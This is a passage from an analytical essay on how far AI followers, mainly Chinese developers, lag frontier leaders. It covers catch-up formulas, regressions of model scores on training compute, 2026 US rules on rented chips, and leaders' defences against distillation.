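In a simplified version, the follower is behind by a capability gap $d$. It gains $a$ points a month from its own research and a fixed share $\delta$ of the remaining gap from what it learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. If the follower has been keeping pace with the leader, its lag in months is

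$$\frac{d}{a+\delta d}$$

If the leader then halts, the follower catches up after

$$T^{*} = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\delta d}{a}\right)$$

Suppose the follower is 30 points behind and at first gains 5 points a month, 1 from its own research and 4 from diffusion. At that rate, it is 6 months behind. But as the gap closes, the follower has less left to learn from the leader, and its gains slow towards 1 point a month. Even if the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up.

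Gan's full model uses the same 6 and 12 months, and 81% of the follower's initial progress in it comes from diffusion. Both lengths of time are assumptions from AI Futures Project's scenario, and the 81% follows from fitting the model to them, so none of these numbers is evidence about real developers. The model also describes a future in which AI systems do much of the research. Still, it gives a reason not to treat a measured lag as the time a leader could pause without losing its lead.

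In Gan's model, catch-up time also depends strongly on the follower's compute. If both sides pause but keep adding chips, the time a follower would need to catch up by secretly restarting falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still 6 months behind, would need only 4.4 months.

### When the rates affect each other

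The formula treats $k$ and $g$ as separate, constant numbers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. In its model, investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, so METR's time horizon grows in proportion to compute. If this is right, a worldwide slowdown in compute would reduce $g$ as well as $k$. A tenfold gap takes 10 months to close at $k=5$ and $g=3$, but would take 15 months if $k$ fell to 3 and $g$ to 2.

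Restricting only the follower's chips would probably have a smaller effect on $g$, because the follower can still learn from research that others fund. But a lag could itself reduce $k$. A follower with a worse model might earn less, buy fewer chips and fall further behind. A delay calculated from today's growth rate would then be too short. A report by RAND, an American research organisation, models two economies competing over artificial general intelligence, with gaps in technology, use and hardware that affect one another. It examines when a temporary lead in technology becomes a lasting constraint on the rival.

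## Testing whether compute keeps leaders ahead

The lags, prices and delays so far all bear on the catch-up claim. The leadership claim, that nobody leads without the most compute or close to it, needs evidence of its own. Mertens and colleagues have the most detailed statistics. For each of their 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, they collected the training compute and the score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They then divided the differences in score into four parts:

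- *scaling*, the effect of more training compute;
- *shared progress*, the better methods that every developer has by a given date;
- *secret sauce*, whatever makes one developer's models better than others trained with the same compute, including its data and any teacher models;
- *model effects*, everything left over.

### The regression

For model $i$, with score $y_i$ (as a fraction, after a correction for guessing) and training compute $c_i$, from developer $j$ in period $t$, they fitted

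$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 for a score of 50% and 2.2 for 90%. It has no ceiling, so it can keep rising by the same amount each time compute grows tenfold. The last three terms stand for shared progress, secret sauce and model effects. The estimate of $\beta_c$ is 0.789, so ten times more compute raises a score of 50% to 69%.

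Any of the other terms converts into compute if we ask how much extra compute would have had the same effect. If shared progress is worth a factor $M$, then $\beta_c \log_{10} M = \delta_t$. For the last of the three periods, July 2024 to March 2025, $\delta_t$ is 0.692 relative to the first, so

$$M = 10^{\delta_t/\beta_c} = 10^{0.692/0.789} \approx 7.5$$

A developer in the first period, which ended in September 2023, therefore needed 7.5 times as much compute for the same score. The middle period gives almost the same factor, 7.8. Three broad periods are probably too few to show when shared methods improved. Taken literally, the two factors would mean that these methods stopped improving around the middle of 2024, which is hard to believe.

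The same conversion gives large differences in efficiency between developers. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Efficiency also varies widely among models from the same developer. A model at the 90th percentile did as well as one at the 10th percentile would have with 41 times more compute.

### Where the 80 to 90% comes from

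Compute accounts for only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. The much-quoted figure of 80 to 90% applies only to the best models. Mertens and colleagues credit compute with 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, and 88% of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model of the last period.

A percentage like this depends on where one starts counting, because every model uses some compute. Starting from about $10^{18}$ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of what Llama 2 70B used, reproduces both published shares. Starting from $10^{21}$ FLOP would change them to 62% and 84%. The percentage therefore describes how far the best models are above a tiny one, not how far the leader is ahead of its closest rival.

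The change from one top model to the next doesn't have this problem. Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. By the estimates Mertens and colleagues used, compute grew about 5,000-fold, from $10^{23.9}$ to $10^{27.6}$ FLOP. This growth contributes $0.789 \times 3.7 = 2.9$, more than the whole rise. Shared progress adds 0.7 and secret sauce adds 0.3, while model effects subtract 1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for its compute.

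For modest scores, compute mattered less and less. Google's Flan-UL2 needed $10^{23.1}$ FLOP to pass a corrected score of 15%, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did it with $10^{21.4}$, a 50-fold fall among the major developers. If small developers are included, the fall is close to 8,000-fold. (The larger number relies on the single cheapest model at each date, so the errors that inflate catch-up rates apply to it as well.)

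### Checking the compute of GPT-4.5

OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues took their figure of $10^{27.6}$ FLOP, or about $4 \times 10^{27}$, from Alan D. Thompson, who runs the website LifeArchitect and estimates training data starting from an assumed ratio of tokens to parameters. They acknowledge that such figures are very uncertain. This one is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch knew of.

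Other evidence also suggests that GPT-4.5 took less than $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip managed 35% of a peak of $10^{15}$ operations per second, the run took between $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ and $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. According to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. If GPT-4.5 had taken $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, GPT-4 would have taken about $4 \times 10^{26}$ in 2023, nearly as much as Grok 4 in 2025.

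The table shows what happens to the scaling term if everything else in the regression stays the same:

| GPT-4.5's training compute | Scaling term | Share of the rise since Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP (Mertens and colleagues) | 2.9 | 115% |
| $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | 2.2 | 87% |
| $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | 1.7 | 66% |

Compute still accounts for the largest part of the rise in every row, but no longer for all of it. GPT-4.5 also looks less wasteful, because its model effect shrinks from −1.3 to −0.1 in the bottom row.

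The slope is also uncertain. When Mertens and colleagues fitted only the 61 larger models from major developers, $\beta_c$ dropped to 0.467 and the factor for shared progress rose from 7.5 to about 51. With that slope and $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, compute explains only about half of the rise. But overestimating the compute of the largest models would make the slope look too flat.

Aware of the problem, Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 models that relied on Thompson's estimates. The top model is then DeepSeek-V3, at 73.2%, and they report that scaling is still the main source of progress at the frontier, with a contribution of 1.5. The scores imply a total rise of 1.8. (Their table gives 2.5, the same total as for GPT-4.5, although its four parts add up to 1.2.)

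This check overestimates DeepSeek-V3's compute at $10^{25.8}$ FLOP, about 19 times the $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ that follows from DeepSeek's report. Counting all of V3's parameters, instead of only the active ones, gives roughly the higher figure. With the lower figure, the scaling term falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and accounts for about a quarter of the rise. Refitting with corrected compute for every model might change the slope, so a quarter isn't a reliable estimate either, but the check can't count as confirmation.

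The data also end just as the frontier was changing. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute these models use while answering. When they did include these models, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, although it was still the largest factor. All the leading models of 2026 came out after the period they studied.

### Explaining scores and explaining leadership

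Even a perfect version of this regression wouldn't show that compute determines who leads. Suppose three developers always have equal amounts of compute and each increases it 5,000-fold, but one has methods twice as good as the others'. According to the regression's slope, the added compute raises that developer's log-odds by 2.9 and the better methods raise them by 0.24. Compute accounts for more than 90% of the developer's progress, but the developer leads only because of its better methods.

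The slope may also include the effects of things other than compute. Developers with a lot of money hire better researchers and buy better data as well as more chips. The secret-sauce term removes these advantages only if they stay constant. If a developer improves its data while enlarging its training runs, part of the benefit from the data ends up in the compute term. Leading can also increase a developer's compute, since a developer with a leading model earns more and can raise more money for chips.

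The regression counts only the compute used in final training runs, but developers with large final runs usually run many experiments too, and these improve their methods. Some of the advantage attributed to secret sauce may therefore come from compute that the regression doesn't count, which would support the claim that compute keeps leaders ahead.

### Leaders with smaller training runs

A better test is to compare developers at the same date and see whether the one with the most compute leads. In several cases, it does not.

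The clearest test is OpenAI's GPT-5. It very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but did better at many useful tasks, such as programming and search, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The post-training techniques behind reasoning models made this possible. Epoch estimates, from limited data, that they let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training performs no better than one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new kind.

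OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks doing so would have taken too many experiments, too much data and too much time while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. In September 2025, Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

Epoch thinks that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop in total, despite its smaller final run, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The smaller run therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI needed less compute to lead. In Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, Lambert also says that OpenAI had been using GPT-4.5 internally to help train other models. If GPT-5 was one of them, some of GPT-4.5's compute should count toward GPT-5's total.

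Reasoning models are also the best example of a method that helped about as much as a tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI, which was not short of chips, got there first with o1, and followers copied it within months. This shows that a new method can change who leads, but not that a developer with little compute can find one first.

GPT-5 was one of several exceptions. Epoch AI points out in the same essay that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Over that time, the compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year, or 56-fold in total. If the largest run always produced the best model, the best models' compute would have grown as fast.

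Some of the large runs did not lead:

- **Llama 4 Behemoth.** Meta used more than three times GPT-4's compute, but the model didn't clearly outperform its best competitors.
- **Grok 3 and Grok 4.** Epoch AI thinks that both were probably inefficient for their size.
- **GPT-4.5.** Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* he believes that OpenAI considered it worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

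These cases don't show that larger runs stopped helping. tmychow estimated how much extra pretraining should help from the sizes and scores of Meta's Llama 3 models, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as that trend predicts. But by the time GPT-4.5 came out, post-training could achieve the same improvement with much less compute.

Developers' total compute matches their ranking somewhat better than the size of their largest training runs does, but not perfectly. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five large American developers, even though it had trained the largest known model. Meta had nearly as much as Anthropic but was not in the lead. Anthropic had about 40% to two thirds of OpenAI's compute, depending on the measure, but its Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026.

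A developer can therefore lead with perhaps half the compute of its richest rival, and having plenty of compute doesn't guarantee a lead. None of these cases involves a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute. They count against the strict claim that the largest budget wins, but fit the looser claim that the winner has the largest budget or close to it.

### How much compute a discovery takes

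A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could still take the lead by finding a better method. Its chances depend on how much compute it takes to find one.

Judging by published research, algorithmic innovations take very little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute of all the experiments in the paper that introduced it and recorded how much hardware the researchers had. The transformer paper's experiments took $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer was about 77 times more efficient than the LSTM at 2017 compute levels.

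Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a limit on total compute or on the number of chips. They could have developed about half with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A limit of eight H100 chips would also have allowed about half. A quarter needed practically no compute, because they do the same calculation faster and researchers can check them without training a model. Such innovations can still need many chips for a short time. ZeRO, which spreads a model's training over many chips, required hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

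He concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. But if discoveries take so little compute, it at first seems puzzling that the leaders spend most of their R&D compute on experiments.

Barnett acknowledges several limitations. He counts the experiments that researchers published but not the failed ideas that came before them. He leaves out most of the later work to check that an idea still helps in large models, and he has no data on closed developers or post-training.

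An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a small test of an idea costs $c_1$ and the idea passes with probability $p_1$. Ideas that pass go on to a large test, which costs $c_2$ and which they pass with probability $p_2$. The average compute for each idea that works is

$$\frac{c_1}{p_1 p_2} + \frac{c_2}{p_2}$$

If a small test takes $10^{20}$ FLOP and a large one takes $10^{23}$, and one idea in 50 passes the small test and one in five of those passes the large one, then each success takes on average 250 small tests and five large ones, or about $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in total. A paper that reported only the successful small test would include about a five-thousandth of that compute.

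Even the full amount is only about a sixth of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute, so a follower of DeepSeek's size would have enough compute to make discoveries, though not as many as the leader. A leader with ten times the compute can run ten times as many tests, as long as it has enough good ideas to try.

The record fits this reading. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for V3, although he warns that developers tend to cite their own work. Epoch AI points out that a shortage of compute pushes developers towards risky ideas that could save a lot of it, while developers with very large training runs lose more if a run fails. But modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Epoch accepts that these may not have needed much compute, but still thinks it significant that rich developers found them.

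The advantage of small budgets may also be fading. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, Barnett expects the median such innovation in 2028 to take $10^{24}$ FLOP, nearly a third of what V3's pretraining took.

### Will diminishing returns bring everyone together?

A different argument against the leadership claim is that leading will stop mattering. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that a developer on a constant $1,000 budget eventually produces nearly as good a model as one whose spending keeps growing. The crux is how quickly returns to compute diminish. They used the formula

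$$L = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

where $L$ is the error in predicting text, $C$ is effective compute and 1.7 is an error that no amount of compute removes. Halving the part above 1.7 takes almost 90 times more compute.

Both developers benefit from hardware that improves $g_h = 1.4$-fold a year and algorithms that improve $g_a = 2.8$-fold. The large developer's spending also grows $g_i = 3.57$-fold. Writing $\alpha$ for the exponent 0.155, the gap between them peaks after

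$$t^{*} = \frac{1}{\alpha \ln g_i}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(g_h g_a g_i)}{\ln(g_h g_a)}\right) \approx 3.3\ \text{years}$$

The calculated gap in prediction error is 0.12 after one year, peaks at 0.20, and falls to 0.09 after ten years. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, the gap peaks after about nine years.

The argument is therefore of little use for predicting the next twelve months. On its own assumptions, a small developer that starts level with the leader falls further behind for more than three years before it starts to gain. The argument supports the idea that capabilities eventually spread, but it gives no reason to expect a small developer to be close to the frontier at any given time before that.

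Gundlach and colleagues also looked for convergence in real scores, with mixed results. The best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens came much closer to the best models overall. But when they compared models with a fixed number of parameters, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap to the best models seemed constant or growing.

Three of the argument's assumptions are open to doubt.

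One assumption behind the result is that all models learn from the same fixed body of human text. That text contains a limited number of skills, so the leader runs out of new ones to learn. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether the result holds for models that learn from reinforcement learning or synthetic data, which can teach skills that the text doesn't contain. Most of the progress since 2024 has come from this kind of training.

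Another assumption is that every developer gets the same improvements in hardware and methods. Mertens and colleagues find large differences between developers and conclude that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. Fogelson and colleagues reply that secrecy only delays convergence, as long as some progress is still shared. They are right about the long run, but a long enough delay would be sufficient for a leader.

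The third, that a small difference in error means a small difference in usefulness, can fail when tasks have many steps. If a model gets each step wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ and can't recover from a mistake, the longest task it can complete half the time has about $0.69/\varepsilon$ steps. A follower that is right 99% of the time at each step can manage 69 steps, while a leader that is right 99.5% of the time can manage 138, twice as many.

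Competition also magnifies small differences. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model scores highest. The leader wins it even with a tiny advantage, so being first still brings rewards as scores converge.

MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026) summarizes the argument for a general audience and suggests that the biggest advantages of huge training budgets may already have arrived. The large jumps in cyber capability that AISI saw in the spring of 2026 don't fit this suggestion well.

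### From matching to overtaking

A follower that matches last year's frontier must still find something the leader doesn't have in order to overtake it. Zhang Yiming banned distillation at ByteDance, apparently because it doesn't help with this. According to AI Under Heaven's translation of a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost, Zhang said that distillation "essentially merely replicates Claude's existing capabilities" and could at best keep narrowing the gap, but would hardly allow ByteDance to surpass the leaders. Zhang's wording here is a translation of a paraphrase, and The Information gave another motive for the ban, which was to avoid angering the White House.

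Others in Chinese AI share the worry. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it closed the gap between originality and imitation. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has said that Chinese breakthroughs have optimised AI models rather than developed their underlying principles.

Imitation could still help a follower overtake the leader. Epoch AI notes that a follower who uses few resources to copy has more left for its own work, and that overtaking is easier from close behind. But to get ahead, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs methods more than ten times as efficient as the leader's at that time, including any the leader keeps secret.

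How likely is that? The spread between models from the same developer gives a very rough idea. If efficiency varies as much as Mertens and colleagues found (41-fold between the 10th and 90th percentiles), follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and has the same average for leader and follower, then a randomly chosen model from the follower beats one from the leader with these probabilities:

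| Leader's training compute ÷ follower's | Chance that the follower's model is better |
|---|---|
| 3 | 30% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 35 | 4% |

The chances of actually taking the lead are probably lower, because the 41-fold spread includes small and specialised models, and developers are unlikely to accept as much variation in their largest runs. The leader also trains several models and releases the best. But the pattern matches the cases above, in which developers with half or a third of a rival's compute sometimes led and nobody led with a tenth.

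In April 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the ways a follower can save compute and came to a similar view. It saw no reason to expect poor developers to innovate faster than rich ones, and it doubted that copied ideas or distillation would save a follower enough compute. It concluded that developers with a tenth as much compute probably can't make up the difference well enough to compete at the frontier, and that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can.

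Epoch's author calls the evidence "pretty limited" and doesn't rule out an upset if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models. The conclusion is also about competing at the frontier as it moves. A developer could fail to do that every year and still match each frontier within twelve months, as the measured lags suggest the best Chinese developers have been doing.

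## Conditions that lengthen or shorten the delay

Followers stayed within a year of the frontier while they could rent American chips abroad and query American models fairly freely. In the autumn of 2026, the US government and the leading developers tightened restrictions on both. Revising an estimate after a change like this means identifying which quantity in the delay formula it affects and recalculating.

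Suppose the leader's final training run is ten times as large as the follower's ($G=10$), the follower's compute grows threefold a year ($k=3$), the catch-up rate is 3 ($g=3$), and help from the leader cuts the compute the follower needs to a third ($s=3$). With these invented values, the formula gives a delay of 7 months, close to the measured lags. The table shows the delay for other values.

| Change | New value | Lag in months |
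|---|---|---|
| None | | 7 |
| The follower loses half its chips | $G=20$ | 10 |
| Its compute grows half as fast | $k=1.5$ | 10 |
| It gets half as much help | $s=1.5$ | 10 |
| Better methods reach it more slowly | $g=2$ | 8 |
| Half the chips, half the growth and half the help | $G=20$, $k=1.5$, $s=1.5$ | 21 |

Halving a follower's chips, its compute growth or the help it receives adds three or four months to the delay in each case, so the length of the delay alone isn't enough to identify which restriction caused it. Halving all three adds 14 months, more than the sum of the separate effects, because a follower whose compute grows slowly takes longer to close every other part of the gap.

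### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

US export rules had long stopped Chinese companies from importing the best American chips, but not from renting them in other countries. In 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. They had rented about 300 servers there, and sending the training data over the internet could have taken months. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips, slightly more than DeepSeek used to train V3.

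The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, has now restricted this route. BIS (2026) said the new rule should keep companies from getting around existing controls by renting from data centres in third countries.

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, since 19 November suppliers of advanced chips have needed a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is roughly 750 H100 chips, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Data centres that share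 work over a network count as one. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

How much could a developer still train below the limit? At 35% of a peak of $10^{15}$ operations per second, 750 H100s would need

$$\frac{3.3 \times 10^{24}}{750 \times 0.35 \times 10^{15}} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds}$$

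to repeat the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3, or about five months. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would take 12 years. On Morrison Foerster's description, a developer could apparently still rent several hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites, which would be enough for many experiments. The rule should therefore hurt large training runs more than small experiments.

According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre with chips already abroad needs permission if it later starts using them to serve Chinese customers above the limit. Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks who its customers are, and treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign.

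The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported a bill to give it this power, which suggests it thought it needed a new law. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives has passed a bill on remote access.

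### Who loses chips, and how many

Developers depend on rented chips to different degrees. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), consultant Paul Triolo said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while other Chinese developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic chips.

Moonshot seems the most exposed. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that its major releases, which now come about every six months, could be 12 months or more apart if it lost all its overseas computing. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027. This would lengthen some measures of the lag more than others. If each new model were still 7 months behind on its release date, a measurement made only on release dates would not change. But a model stays on the market until its successor replaces it, and meanwhile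 the frontier moves on. Averaged over every day, the lag would grow by half of the extra wait, or three months. (Other Chinese developers might release better models in between, so the national lag could grow less.)

80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Losing all of those chips would triple the compute gap and add six months to the lag in the example above. The rule alone can't have that large an effect, because many of the chips are already in China.

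After Washington threatened to restrict Malaysia's supply of AI chips, Malaysia introduced an export permit for them. According to 80,000 Hours, China then imported about 80% fewer servers from Malaysia and Singapore. This drop doesn't measure how much computing power China lost, since buyers may have found other routes or rented chips instead.

The November rule already appears to be limiting access to chips. The Business Times cites other outlets' reports that Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to four South-east Asian countries. At the $2 per chip-hour DeepSeek assumed, $150 million would buy about 27 times the chip time used to train V3, though Blackwell chips are faster than the ones DeepSeek used and cost more to rent. Moonshot is also looking for chips in Europe, but the rule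 applies worldwide.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and VOA reports that BIS will decide case by case. If BIS refuses most applications, and the training compute of the largest Chinese models then stops growing, the rule is working. If BIS grants most of them, or developers split their work across smaller sites, $G$ may hardly change. The later date for Kimi K4 is still a prediction.

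### Why Z.ai's model is late

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. Tom's Hardware attributes the delay to reduced access to chips. But a source in the Reuters report says that better defences against distillation partly caused the delay, and that the chip rule could now push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

The new rule probably didn't cause the original delay, because it took effect only on 19 November and gave existing data centres another 90 days. Z.ai may have had trouble getting chips before then, but Reuters doesn't report that. The evidence comes from anonymous sources and a single late model, and developers often miss planned dates for ordinary technical reasons. In late November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says it performs as well as models with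 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, better methods have made up for part of the delay.

### Chinese chips and tightly linked systems

Followers could replace American chips with Chinese ones, mainly Huawei's. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin R200 does 17 to 25 times as many low-precision operations per second as Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT, depending on the kind of work, but has only twice the memory.

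Total operations per second are also an incomplete measure, because a large model has to be spread over chips that exchange data very quickly. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.5 would take up 3 terabytes, so its parameters alone would need 21 of the Ascend chips, which have 144 gigabytes of memory each, or 11 of the Rubin chips, which have 288. Common servers have fast links between eight chips, while Nvidia's newer racks have them between 72. A developer with many ordinary servers might therefore have enough chips in total and still find the largest models impractical to train and run.

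Enough eight-chip servers can replace a large rack. DeepSeek's report on V3, for example, describes generating answers with 320 chips spread over 40 servers. But chips on slower links spend more time waiting for data. If a follower's chips reach only half the utilisation of the leader's in a large run, $G$ doubles even though the number of chips stays the same.

Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the real test will be how well models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform. He expects the gap to widen at first, but thinks the switch could make Chinese developers harder to cut off later. If he is right, the rule increases $G$ now and weakens the effect of future restrictions.

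The leaders' compute could also grow more slowly. Larger clusters take longer to build, and Epoch AI calculates that this would delay a trillion-dollar cluster of chips from around 2030, on current trends, to around 2035. If the leader's growth slowed from 5-fold to 3-fold a year while the follower kept growing 3-fold, the follower would stop falling another three months behind each year. Epoch acknowledges that developers can sometimes build faster. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the usual year or two.

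### Making a leader's model harder to copy

Defences against distillation reduce $s$, the help a follower gets from the leader. Leaders had already hidden their models' full reasoning, but distillers found ways to extract some of it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) says that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. That figure is for reasoning tokens, according to the Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

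*Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, describes some of Anthropic's methods for protecting Claude from copiers. Anthropic now keeps reasoning separate between conversations and accounts, and filters out suspicious requests. Since 24 September it has charged for some requests that it blocks, which makes repeated attempts expensive. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of a campaign. The figures come from Anthropic's internal evaluations, and the company doesn't know how long the defences will hold.

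Even if the figures are right, $s$ could fall by much less than 90%. In September, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation, according to The Business Times. If the cut applied evenly to all of them, 2 to 20 million would remain, more than the roughly 800,000 examples DeepSeek needed to train the small models it distilled from R1. But a follower that wants to copy a broad range of skills probably needs many more examples than DeepSeek did.

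A follower can also switch to distilling from another developer's models. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. If the replacement models are nearly as good, $s$ falls only a little. Defences at one or two companies therefore have limited effect as long as another developer sells open access to a model of similar strength.

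Still, the same source said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot down, and another source said the same of Z.ai. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is also struggling with hidden reasoning. Moonshot denies that distillation produced the gains in Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's design. If that is true, blocking distillation would have made little difference to that model.

The US government might add penalties. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to intellectual property theft. Foreign organisations on the Entity List need a licence to receive American goods, so a listed company could lose access to chips as well. A listing would then both increase $G$ and reduce $s$. The Straits Times reports that Chinese developers have asked their industry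 regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection. This suggests that they take the dispute seriously, but doesn't show that they have stopped distilling.

Chan expects distillation defences to affect followers sooner than the chip rule, because developers use distilled data in post-training, which produces the updates between flagships. Limits on rented chips would affect followers later, in the large pretraining runs for new flagships. This gives a rough way to tell the two effects apart. If updates to existing Chinese models start to bring smaller gains while pretraining runs keep growing, the more likely cause is less distilled data from the leaders' models. If updates stay strong but new flagships are late or small, a shortage of chips is more likely.

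How much of the lag is at stake? ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the US. With $k \cdot g = 9$, removing seven months requires

$$s = 9^{7/12} \approx 3.6$$

which is close to the Institute for Progress's factor of four for distillation. The agreement isn't independent confirmation, because ChinaTalk's article draws on the institute's work. ChinaTalk also counts more than distillation. Its article prefers the term "drafting", from cyclists who ride in another's slipstream, and includes proven efficiency gains, shared training data, published ideas and theft. If distillation accounts for only some of the seven months, stopping it would add fewer than seven.

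### Models and features that leaders withhold

In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use GPT-6 Astra's full hacking capabilities. At the end of that month, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted initial access, according to Business Today.

Withholding a model prevents followers from using it to train their own, but it also distorts the measured lag. Suppose a leader finishes a model in month 0, and a follower with immediate access to it would match it seven months later. The leader waits six months before releasing it. The table shows two extreme outcomes, assuming the follower releases its own model as soon as it is ready.

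| | Leader's release | Follower's match | Public lag | Lag since the leader finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | Month 0 | Month 7 | 7 months | 7 months |
| Wait; follower doesn't need the leader's model | Month 6 | Month 7 | 1 month | 7 months |
| Wait; follower can't start without it | Month 6 | Month 13 | 7 months | 13 months |

In the middle row, the follower seems to have almost caught up, although nothing has changed. In the bottom row, it has fallen six months further behind, but its public lag is the same. Followers are probably somewhere between the two, since they do some work of their own and learn from older models.

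ChinaTalk's article predicts that release delays will preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it. Checking this would require knowing when leaders finish their models, or tests by a government institute with early access. Public scores can't confirm the prediction, and could even make the follower look like the leader if the follower's scores come out before the leader's model does.

### AI systems that speed up their developer's research

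A leader can use a model for its own research before anyone else has access to it. Suppose this gives the leader better methods that raise the value of its compute by an extra factor $a$ each year, and none of them leak. Each year of the leader's progress then adds

$$\frac{\ln(a\,k_L/k_F)}{\ln(k_F\,g)}$$

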